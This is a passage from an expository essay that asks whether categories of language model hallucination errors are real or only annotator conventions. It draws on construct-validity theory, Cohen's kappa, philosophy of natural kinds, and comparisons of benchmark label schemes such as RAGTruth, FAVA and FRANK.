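# Do Taxonomies of Language Model Errors Reflect Real Distinctions or Annotator Conventions?

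## What an error category claims, and how the claim can be tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. When generating text, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. No step in this loop compares the text with the facts. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) notes that always picking the most probable token would minimise the chance of error at each step if the probabilities were good estimates, but that working systems adjust the probabilities and depart from this rule.

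A hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds the word DEEPSEEK contains. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

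Both answers are fluent and false, but they look like different failures. Anyone who can spell can count a letter in a word, whereas no pattern in a body of text would let anyone work out one man's birthday. Kalai and colleagues explain both errors with one statistical theory, in which training produces errors even when the training text contains none. They trace the wrong letter count to the model's poor representation of spelling, and the wrong birthday to the arbitrariness of the fact. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly trained model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The same researchers argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that tests that score only accuracy reward a model for guessing, which is a cause common to both errors.

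Every error taxonomy, a set of named and defined categories into which people sort model errors, involves deciding whether errors belong to one type or two. Researchers count errors by type for practical reasons. Two models with the same error rate can fail in different ways, and a buyer may tolerate one kind of failure but not the other. A developer who finds that most errors are missing facts might connect the model to a search engine, which would do little to prevent reasoning errors. If a type of error becomes more common after a change in training, that is a clue to its cause. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that help to analyse causes and remedies as well as detect errors. The field is still some way from that goal. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), only 35 percent of recent hallucination papers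 define the term as confident incorrectness, and the confusion over definitions obscures causes and holds back targeted remedies.

### Construct validity

If researchers report that 40 percent of a model's errors are invented facts, the narrow reading is that labellers, following their instructions, chose that label for 40 percent of the errors. That reading can be disputed only by questioning how carefully the labellers worked. Engineers usually also infer that these errors have something in common besides the label, so that whatever fixes some of them will probably fix the rest. Psychologists have been arguing about inferences of this form for seventy years.

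Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, developed the idea for traits such as anxiety, which have no definitive measure. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the scores to predict sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs further support, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. More data can distinguish the two interpretations. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the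 others because they make the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relations around a construct its nomological network. An error type such as "invented fact" therefore needs more than a definition. Researchers also have to state what else should be true of invented facts and false of other errors, in enough detail that results could contradict them. Repeated negative results refute the claim, but positive results never prove it. Cronbach and Meehl would have researchers report a measure's degree of validity instead of pronouncing it valid.

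They also allow a measure to replace the judgements it was first based on. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and later relied on the readings over that sense because they were more regular. Similarly, a measurement of model errors that starts out imitating human labels might eventually justify a different set of labels.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, split the evidence for a measure's validity into two parts. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of things it should differ from. Much of the psychology they reviewed lacked one or the other. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with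 the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test, so sharing a method produced a far stronger correlation than sharing a trait. In another study, three subtests of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another and between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, which gives little support for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

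A labeller who dislikes an answer and marks it down in several categories would reproduce the courtesy result exactly. Researchers cannot detect this from a single labelling pass with one set of instructions, because every category was labelled by the same method.

Research on language models has adopted these ideas late and unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduce benchmarks. Of these articles, 78.2 percent define what they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions are contested. Evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4 percent of the articles, and 16 percent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that when researchers extract underlying abilities from many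 benchmark scores with the statistics psychologists use on people, the "ability" they find is often just model size, because bigger models do better at nearly everything. The same problem can affect error types. If invented facts and reasoning slips both become rarer as models grow, their rates will correlate across models even if the two have nothing else in common.

### What agreement between labellers can establish

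Most papers that defend an error taxonomy do so with a figure for inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent labellers give the same item the same label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain why the raw percentage misleads. Two people who label at random with two categories will agree on half the items, and on more than half if both favour the same category. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

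kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is how far the labellers' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. In an invented example, labellers A and B sort 100 errors into two types.

| | B: invented fact | B: reasoning slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
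| A: invented fact | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: reasoning slip | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 items, so observed agreement is 0.80. Labeller A chooses "invented fact" 60 percent of the time and B 50 percent, so by chance both would choose it on 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the items. Both would choose "reasoning slip" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

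Bland (2015), in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, quotes two verbal scales on which 0.60 falls at the top of "moderate", and warns against relying on such scales. In one of his examples, an observer who answers "no" to everything agrees with a colleague on 80 items out of 100, because the colleague says "no" 80 times, and kappa is rightly 0. But kappa also depends on how common a category is. Bland gives a formula for labellers who are each right with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90 percent, kappa is 0.64 when half the items belong to the category and 0.25 when one in twenty does, even though the labellers are equally skilled in both cases. A low kappa for a rare error type may therefore reflect little more than its rarity, and kappas from collections with different mixtures of errors are not directly comparable.

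When kappa is high, Artstein and Poesio infer that the labellers have understood the guidelines in the same way. They treat such reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, suppose a rulebook called a false sentence of fewer than twenty words a "compact error" and a longer one an "extended error". Labellers could reach a kappa close to 1 by counting words, but the boundary would be an annotator convention, meaning that it exists only because somebody wrote it down. Real taxonomies have more plausible rules, so their conventional parts are harder to spot.

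Using a language model as a labeller does not solve the problem. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored the romantic attraction. The researchers knew which couples had later exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.21 and 0.35, but each set correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both the model and the humans had treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. This single study of prediction shows that a shared mistake can produce agreement, but not how often it does. Pita also cites an experiment in which replacing the labels on a prompt's worked examples with random ones reduced performance by at most 5 percent, so when models do the labelling, agreement may not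 even indicate that they followed the rulebook.

Low agreement between annotators is ambiguous too. It means the labels can't be used as a measurement, because a count that other annotators can't reproduce has little meaning, but the distinction may still be real. Two different processes inside a model might produce sentences that look alike, and then no amount of training would help readers tell them apart.

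### Kinds, conventions and useful groupings

Agreement, then, leaves open what sort of thing a category is. Philosophers of science have three broad answers.

One claim is that the category is a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not the interests of the people who do the grouping. Chemical elements are the standard example. For less tidy subjects, which presumably include language model errors, the leading theory is Richard Boyd's, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a shared mechanism keeps them together. An individual can lack one or two of the properties and still belong, as an oddly coloured blackbird is still a blackbird. "Invented fact" would be a kind in this sense if its instances shared a set of features, perhaps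 specific names and dates, a confident tone, and a different answer each time someone repeats the question, and if one process in the model produced the whole set. Engineers have reason to hope for this, because a shared mechanism would explain why a fix that worked on past cases should work on new ones.

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) object in *Scientific kinds* that Boyd's theory leaves out many of the kinds that scientists use. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that property clusters do not define natural kinds and only describe how some of them come about. If they are right, failing to find one mechanism behind an error type is evidence against the type being real, but does not by itself show that it is only a convention.

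Conventionalists hold that people, not nature, fix the boundaries between categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong form of this view, on which there are no natural divisions, from a weak form, on which the divisions people actually use are unlikely to be natural. The strong form doesn't help here because it applies to chlorine as much as to hallucination, and no experiment on a model could count for or against it. The weak form is an open hypothesis about any given taxonomy. It implies that the labelling instructions determined the boundaries, and that other instructions would have put them elsewhere with equal justification.

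Two research teams could divide the same errors differently and both capture real distinctions, so the number of rival taxonomies does not prove that error categories are merely annotator conventions. The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world supports many cross-cutting classifications, each grounded in real properties. A gardener and a botanist, for example, can use "lilies" for different groups of plants without either being mistaken. A single well-established name can also hide a division, as "jade" does by covering two different minerals.

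On the remaining view, a category is a useful grouping and needs no deeper basis. "Culinary vegetables" is such a category because it is useful to cooks. Similarly, a company might sort model errors by how much they harm customers or by which team has to fix them. It would be beside the point to object that errors in the same category have different causes.

Psychiatry has faced the same question about its diagnoses. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) report that agreement between clinicians improved dramatically, at least in research settings, after psychiatrists adopted diagnostic manuals with explicit criteria. This did not settle whether the diagnoses picked out separate disorders, and the official lists made that question easy to forget, because people assume that a named and carefully defined condition explains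 the symptoms. Saying that a model gave a false answer because it hallucinated makes the same mistake. Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis "valid" only if it has a natural boundary or a clear qualitative difference at some deeper level, such as a chromosome or a type of tissue damage. A diagnosis has "utility" if it provides real information about the likely course of an illness or its response to treatment, or leads to testable ideas about its causes. By these standards, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not been shown to be valid, but many were still extremely useful.

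For Kendell and Jablensky, a category is either valid or not, whatever the context, while its utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using it. Schizophrenia, for example, is an indispensable concept for clinicians but may be of little use to a scientist looking for the genes behind psychosis. Kendell and Jablensky's notion of validity is stricter than Cronbach and Meehl's older one, which treats a good record of prediction as evidence that a construct is sound. The difference matters when a study finds that an error type responds to a particular remedy. The finding supports the type's validity in the older sense, but by the stricter definition it shows only that the type is useful, not that its boundary is real.

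Kendell and Jablensky add that most of the studies that might have found natural boundaries in psychiatry had never been done, so the boundaries were closer to unknown than to absent. Researchers who work on language models have less excuse for leaving the question open, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times, change one word, and examine its internal computations.

### A category or a cut on a continuum

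For Kendell and Jablensky, a natural boundary is a "zone of rarity", a region between two groups that contains few, though not necessarily no, cases. For example, some people carry the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only part of their cells, but they are few enough that the category is still distinct. Chemical elements are separated more strictly, since no atom has a number of protons between chlorine's seventeen and argon's eighteen. High blood pressure has no such boundary. Blood pressure varies smoothly across the population, so doctors have to choose the threshold for hypertension on practical grounds.

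Many error categories could be like hypertension, which is defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale. For example, a model's confidence in an answer, however one estimates it, is a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose how high it must be for an error to count as "confident". Suppose 100 errors are spread evenly over that range. A threshold of 0.8 yields 20 confident errors and a threshold of 0.7 yields 30, though the model has not changed. If the errors instead cluster near 0.1 and 0.95, with almost none in between, any threshold in the gap gives nearly the same count, and we would need to explain why the errors form two clusters.

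An easy way to check any category is therefore to alter its definition slightly and count again. General population surveys of depression did this by accident. Kendell and Jablensky report that quite minor differences in definition led to large differences in how many people were counted as having the condition, which they took as a sign that the boundary did not fall in a natural gap. A related check uses a variable outside the definition, such as the chance that a correction succeeds. If that chance declines gradually as confidence rises, confidence is useful information but the cutoff is arbitrary. An abrupt drop at some level may indicate a real division.

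The twenty-word rule shows why people confuse the two situations. Long sentences contain more claims than short ones, which gives them more room for error, so "extended errors" might well differ from "compact errors" on several measures. But sentence length would explain all of these differences, and a cutoff at twenty words would be no better justified than one at nineteen. A difference in averages between two groups of errors therefore doesn't, on its own, show that they are distinct kinds.

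### Four tests

An error category can therefore face four questions, each of which it might pass or fail separately.

1. Do labellers who work independently from the written definition reproduce the category?
2. Is it separable from its rivals, or do the same errors keep qualifying for several categories at once?
3. Does it predict how the model behaves in some respect that the definition leaves out?
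4. Does it correspond to a distinct process inside the model?

Reproduction is the weakest requirement, because the twenty-word rule would meet it. Low overlap in the labels is not enough to show separation, since labellers who must choose exactly one category per error cannot produce any overlap. A more informative test is to let labellers mark every category for which they see evidence, then count how often one error receives several marks.

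Testing a category by its predictions can be circular. If researchers define a type as "errors that the model corrects when someone rewords the question", then the response to rewording cannot also be evidence for the type. The evidence has to come from outside the definition, such as whether those errors also respond differently to a supplied document, or whether the pattern holds for new questions and a different model. A category that passed such tests would have utility in Kendell and Jablensky's sense, even if its boundary were a matter of choice.

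The search for an internal process is closest to what Boyd's theory requires. In psychology, Cronbach and Meehl recommend observing how people arrive at their answers, and mention a navy aptitude test whose single score turned out to depend on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. With language models, researchers can also read the internal numbers directly. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict a property such as whether an answer is correct. But if the invented facts in a dataset mostly concern people and the reasoning slips mostly concern arithmetic, a probe can separate them by topic without showing how either arises. Matching the topics rules out that explanation. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering the internal numbers while the model runs and checking whether one type of error becomes rarer while the other stays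 as common as before.

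## How hallucination categories are defined

Each of these tests starts from a written definition, but the definitions classify errors by very different properties. Some use the output's relation to a body of evidence, while others use the mistake's linguistic form, severity or presumed cause. Many taxonomies mix these properties. For example, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists logical inconsistencies, temporal disorientation and ethical violations side by side. Since every error has all of these properties, two researchers can label the same error correctly without using any of the same labels.

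### One false sentence under four schemes

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source. In its example, a document reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the document gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may well be true.

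*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and the model answers from them. A "conflict" contradicts the documents, and "baseless information" goes beyond them. Either can be evident or subtle, which gives four labels. Labellers marked an Evident Conflict where a model wrote that the best ultrasound pictures come between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy but the passage gave weeks 24 to 30. The wrong vaccine year would get the same label, since the definition mentions incorrect numbers.

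Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) present the FAVA scheme in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. They compare the output with web pages that a search algorithm finds, whether or not the model ever saw them, and subdivide contradictions by form. A single substitution can repair an Entity error, such as a wrong day in Lionel Messi's date of birth. A Relation error has a wrong verb, preposition or adjective, and a Sentence error needs more than a change of phrase. The Ebola sentence contains an Entity error because replacing 2021 with 2019 repairs it.

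In *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) classify the hallucinations in their dataset, HILT, by subject matter, severity and "orientation". A wrong date is a Numeric Nuisance, a type they consider mild on a scale of mild, moderate and alarming. The orientation is "factual mirage" if the prompt was true and "silver lining" if it was false. Their prompts were news tweets and fact-checked headlines, so applying the scheme to a summary takes it slightly beyond its original use.

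Suppose somebody edits the document after the model has finished. One edit removes every clue to the date, and another replaces it with the wrong date, 2021.

| Scheme | Document gives 2019 | Document gives no date | Document gives 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | No hallucination |
| Niu and colleagues (RAGTruth) | Evident Conflict | Evident Baseless Information | No hallucination |
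| Mishra and colleagues (FAVA) | Entity | Entity | Entity |
| Rawte and colleagues (HILT), subject and severity | Numeric Nuisance, mild | Numeric Nuisance, mild | Numeric Nuisance, mild |
| Rawte and colleagues (HILT), orientation | Factual mirage | Factual mirage | Silver lining |

The model's sentence is the same, and equally false, in every column. A less careful edit makes the error harder to classify. If the editor deletes "2019" but leaves "five years after the initial outbreak in 2014", the document still implies the year, so the summary still contradicts it. But a labeller has to add five to 2014 to see the contradiction, and RAGTruth's definitions of evident and subtle conflict don't clearly cover that case.

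### Evidence the model read and evidence only the labeller read

The edits in this example cannot have affected the model's output, because they were made after the model produced it. Normally the model reads the document first, so the label may carry some information about how the error arose. If the document gives the date as 2019 and the model writes 2021, the model has failed to use an available date. If the document gives no date, the model must have got one from somewhere else. These could be two different processes, and an experiment could test whether they are. This reasoning doesn't apply when the label depends on evidence that only the labeller saw.

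FAVA separates Invented errors from Unverifiable ones, though Mishra and colleagues admit in a footnote that the two are "highly related". An Invented error involves something that doesn't exist, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick". An Unverifiable error is a factual claim that no web page supports or contradicts, such as a statement that Messi enjoys singing to family. The distinction depends on whether a labeller can verify that the thing does not exist, so a labeller with a better search engine could move an error from Unverifiable to Invented without any change in the model.

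The same dependence appears in *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from answers to factual questions. GPT-4 and then human annotators compared about 12,000 sentences with reference documents and marked each as correct, contradictory, unverifiable or "no fact" (nothing to check). GPT-4 first read a window of 400 tokens from an English reference document, or 540 from a Chinese one. If a sentence remained unverifiable because the search had missed the right passage, the researchers made the window six times as long and tried again. Any label that changed at this stage had depended on the length of the window.

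Even with the right passage, choosing between contradictory and unverifiable can require a guess about the intended claim. One ANAH answer credits the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam with a book called "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle" and with contributions to the decimal system. The annotation marks the decimal system claim as unverifiable but the book as contradictory, and corrects the title to "On the division of a quadrant of a circle". But the reference only states that Khayyam's surviving works include certain titles, which doesn't rule out another book. The correction makes sense if the answer was meant to name the listed title and got it wrong. On that reading, a labeller using FAVA's definitions might call the book an Entity error, or they might call it Invented if no such book exists.

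Some evidence suggests that conflict and baseless information differ in more than name. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a detector that looks for parts of an answer that don't align with the source text. On RAGTruth it found 75.8 percent of the evident and 82.9 percent of the subtle baseless information, but only 15.8 percent of the evident and 18.3 percent of the subtle conflicts. Whether an error was evident or subtle made much less difference than whether it was a conflict or baseless information. The researchers suspect that the detector picks up baseless information because, by definition, the source lacks it. The result is therefore good evidence that the labellers applied the definition, but weak evidence that models produce the two kinds of error differently.

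Other boundaries in RAGTruth are explicit conventions. If a model adds that a restaurant accepts credit cards and the documents don't mention it, Niu and colleagues count a hallucination even if the claim is true. They reason that models often get such details wrong and that developers usually tell models to stay within the documents. A second rule covers models that read a blank field in a business record as "no". It classifies this as Evident Baseless Information because the dataset normally expresses negation with "False" or "No". Niu and colleagues flag each of these two cases separately, so anyone who prefers a different rule can recount, which few datasets make so easy.

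### Form, severity and presumed cause

FAVA records the form of an error only if the error is a contradiction. Its other labels (Invented, Subjective and Unverifiable) describe what kind of support a claim has or could have. Entity errors made up 48.3 percent of the errors that Mishra and colleagues found in the outputs of three models. That figure leaves out wrong names in unverifiable claims, so it does not show what share of all errors involve a wrong name or date. FAVA also counts "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" as an error, under Subjective, whereas a labeller following ANAH's rules could mark it "no fact" instead.

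Rawte and colleagues judge severity mainly by how far the added material departs from the topic of the prompt, while Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, judges it by consequences. If a summary of a medical consultation falsely reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, but the same false report about the patient's wife would probably have no effect. The two errors could have exactly the same form and cause, so classifying them by their consequences is useful to a hospital but not for learning about the model.

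Causes are the hardest property to identify from a text, but standard definitions included them early on. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes intrinsic hallucinations as the result of combining information from the document, and extrinsic ones as output that ignores the document altogether. A labeller can see the document and the summary, but not whether the model ignored anything. The paper's examples offer a test that a labeller can apply, since they treat a term as extrinsic if the document never introduces it. By that standard, the "2021" in the Ebola summary looks extrinsic because the number appears nowhere in the document, but the later survey classifies it as intrinsic because it contradicts the document.

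The meanings of these terms have kept changing since. In HILT, an "intrinsic factual mirage" is a correct answer with extra facts attached, such as that Paris is also the world fashion capital, while a plain factual error is extrinsic. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) attribute intrinsic hallucinations to internal inconsistency. A researcher who reports that a remedy works on "intrinsic" errors could therefore be using the word in any of four senses.

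Some designers explicitly draw category boundaries to make labelling consistent. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, includes design rules that give every type exactly one place in the tree. A concept that has its own top-level category may not appear again under another, such as Reasoning Error, because annotators would then have to choose between two defensible paths. The rules also require merging near-synonyms such as "Citation Year Substitution" and "Publication Year Inaccuracy". These rules are sensible for collecting consistent data, but they also mean that when annotators agree often, it is partly because the rules removed choices they would have disagreed on, including cases where an error really did belong in both places.

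### Lining up the label sets

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compare the label sets of existing benchmarks and find recurring groups. One group contains RAGTruth's Conflict, ANAH's Contradictory and FAVA's contradiction labels. Another contains RAGTruth's Baseless Information, FAVA's Invented and Unverifiable, and the "Out-of-Article" label of the summarisation benchmark FRANK. Belikova and Rykov call the correspondences many-to-many, meaning that a label in one scheme may match several in another, and vice versa.

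The restaurant example shows why renaming the labels would not fix this. The claim about credit cards counts as baseless information in RAGTruth. Under FAVA, a labeller might find a web page that confirms it and record no error, find one that refutes it and record a contradiction, or find nothing and record Unverifiable. Likewise, a FAVA Entity error can be a conflict, baseless information or no error in RAGTruth, as the Ebola table shows. Translating a label from one scheme to the other requires rechecking the output against the other scheme's evidence.

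Categories that cut across each other can still be real, as with the two uses of "lilies", but a result about "contradictions" on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another just because both use that name. Belikova and Rykov go further and treat hallucination as a property of a whole configuration (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit of text under evaluation) rather than of a model. That is right for labels that describe how an output relates to evidence, but it would not be right for a category that corresponded to an internal process.

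Benchmarks also differ in where their errors come from. Natural errors are ones that models make while doing the intended task, as in RAGTruth. Induced errors, which Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural, also come from the model, but under conditions that researchers set up to make errors likely. For the dataset PsiloQA, for example, they withheld the context a model needed to answer. Synthetic errors are ones that researchers construct deliberately, as in HaluEval, whose designers generated and filtered hallucinated answers.

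Synthetic errors are risky evidence about whether error types are real, because whoever makes them works from the types' definitions. To train the FAVA detector, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors of each type into correct passages. For the FAVA benchmark, they labelled about 1,000 real model responses, although Belikova and Rykov list the benchmark as synthetic. Entity errors make up nearly half of the errors in the real responses, while each of the six types has a share of roughly 15 percent in the training data. A classifier that tells the inserted types apart may only have learned how GPT-4 responds to six different instructions.

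### How researchers define the term

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Five gave no definition, and 11 did not make clear what source the labellers had compared the output with. Most used the model's input as the standard, and only seven used external knowledge. The evaluations were generally vague about whether a claim had to contradict the source or merely go beyond it to count as a hallucination.

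Some of the definitions that Schmidtová and colleagues collected are incompatible. A clinical study counted missing or incorrect information as a hallucination if it could lead to errors in treatment after discharge, while a machine translation study treated omissions as a separate problem. If a summary left out a drug allergy, that would be a hallucination under the clinical definition but not under the translation one. Another definition gave the same score of 1 to gibberish and to any text with even one thing "that is not correct". Schmidtová and colleagues assigned each paper to one reader and did not measure agreement among themselves, though two of them later rechecked all the entries. This leaves some doubt about borderline cases but little about the overall findings.

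*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* audits a different collection, 91 text-based papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. The largest group, 40 percent, counts any factual error as a hallucination, however tentatively the model puts it. Another 35 percent define hallucination as confident or plausible error, 21 percent as output that is unfaithful to a given context, and 4 percent as output that is inconsistent with itself.

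How a definition treats expressions of uncertainty can change the number of hallucinations counted. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for image descriptions, tells annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", but to mark any factual claim they cannot verify from the image. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, also restrict the term to statements without qualifying language. Under such rules, a developer could reduce a model's hallucination rate by training it to hedge, even if it got the same number of facts wrong. The hedging may still help readers know when to check a claim.

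Researchers' preferences differ from their practice. In a survey from the same audit, 23 of 24 first authors on hallucination papers said that hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, 79.2 percent chose whether the model has the relevant knowledge, and 75.0 percent chose whether the error originates in the training data or during generation. Few chose the type of task. The respondents answered before seeing the audit's proposed taxonomy, so it did not prompt them. Still, the sample is small, and their agreement shows what kind of category they want, not that such categories exist. The widely used labels mostly record how a text compares with a reference rather than either of the preferred dimensions.

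### Where inference ends and hallucination begins

Even a scheme with one agreed source needs a rule for which inferences the source supports. Reiter points out that summaries of medical consultations can contain inferred statements that are likely but not certain, and leaves open whether these are hallucinations. A reader's comment under the post gives a sharper example. If a patient's record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary that mentions dependence on insulin adds nothing, because type 1 diabetes implies it. If the record lists type 2 diabetes, the same words are a hallucination unless the record mentions insulin elsewhere. The labeller needs medical knowledge to tell these cases apart. The commenter adds that no factual statement makes sense without some common-sense inferences, such as that a patient has two arms, and that some of these hold only if the record doesn't contradict them.

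Existing definitions differ on which inferences from a source count as hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* exempts anything that a reader can infer from the document. Niu and colleagues list "inferred details" and "commonly observed norms" under Subtle Baseless Information. A cautious inference may therefore be faithful under the first definition and an error under the second. Strength of inference is also a matter of degree, so this boundary looks more like the threshold for high blood pressure than a gap between two kinds.

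Readers can detect the error in another of Reiter's examples without checking a source. A consultation summary contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and a statement that the patient's father had colon cancer. At least one of these must be false, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which sentence to label as an error.

### Definitions relative to a task

A definition of hallucination can vary with the task and still be sound, provided the task fixes what counts as evidence. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone working on general question answering would call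 it correct. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that both researchers are applying the same concept with different standards of truth.

They ask anyone who measures hallucination to specify three things:

1. a reference world *W*, which determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the state of a chess game;
2. a view *V*, the part of that world that the model can see;
3. a conflict policy *P*, which determines which source wins when sources disagree.

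An evaluator then splits the output *y* into separate claims and assigns each claim *c* a value, *T*(*c*), of true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if *T*(*c*) = false for at least one claim. With the document as the reference world, the Ebola claim is false in the first column of the table, unknown in the second and true in the third. With the real world as the reference, it is false in all three. The RAGTruth and FAVA labels for the sentence therefore don't conflict, because they are based on different reference worlds.

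This definition works well for contradictions and less well for additions. A claim that the document doesn't mention is "unknown" and therefore not a hallucination, so the definition would exclude baseless information, the most common kind of hallucination in RAGTruth. An evaluator can include it by stipulating that the document is complete, so that whatever is absent counts as false, as Liu and colleagues do in an example about a company's earnings report. But then contradictions and additions both count as false, and the definition no longer separates them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such choices to the designer, and ask only that designers state them.

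*HalluWorld* (2026) builds on this definition with grid worlds, chess and computer-terminal tasks. The designer can specify everything in these artificial settings, so a program can track the true state and label answers without human judgement. The strongest models made almost no mistakes about what they could observe directly, but they made errors when they had to remember earlier observations or work out what an action would cause. The labels don't depend on annotators' habits, and the error rates differ by type. The types may have different sources, or some questions may just be harder than others. No such program exists for open-ended medical or legal questions. Norman and colleagues would have a human expert in the field supply the standard, which makes the definition depend on human judgement again.

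A fixed standard of evidence makes labels comparable and checkable, but does not show why the model went wrong. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, excluding those where the model may be aware of its uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. Their formula cannot distinguish these cases because it compares only the output with the reference. A model that has stored the wrong year for the Ebola vaccine and one that is guessing can both write "2021" and get the same label.

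## How consistently people apply the categories

To count errors by type, an annotator must decide three things about each text: whether it contains an error, where the error begins and ends, and which type it is. Two people may agree that the Ebola summary is wrong but mark different words, perhaps "2021" or "approved in 2021". They may also mark the same words but name different types. High agreement on one decision is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on the other two, and the highest published agreement figures are only for whether a text contains an error.

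### Three annotators per sentence

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) separately measured annotators' agreement that an error existed and their agreement on its type. Their dataset, FRANK, has seven error categories drawn from linguistic theory. They illustrate the categories with bad summaries of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

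| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | The FDA rejected the vaccine |
| Entity | A main participant | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing antecedent | "They say", when the summary has not mentioned any scientists |
| Discourse link | The order or logic connecting statements | Human trials come before sequencing the virus's DNA |
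| Out of article | Content that the article lacks | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

Three crowd workers judged each of the 4,942 sentences in 2,250 model-written summaries of 500 news articles. They first decided whether the sentence was factual and, if not, chose one or more categories. On the yes-or-no question, Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two annotators, was 0.58, and on average 91 percent of annotators sided with the majority. That percentage cannot fall below 67, because at least two out of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question. An average of 91 percent implies that all three agreed on about 73 percent of the sentences.

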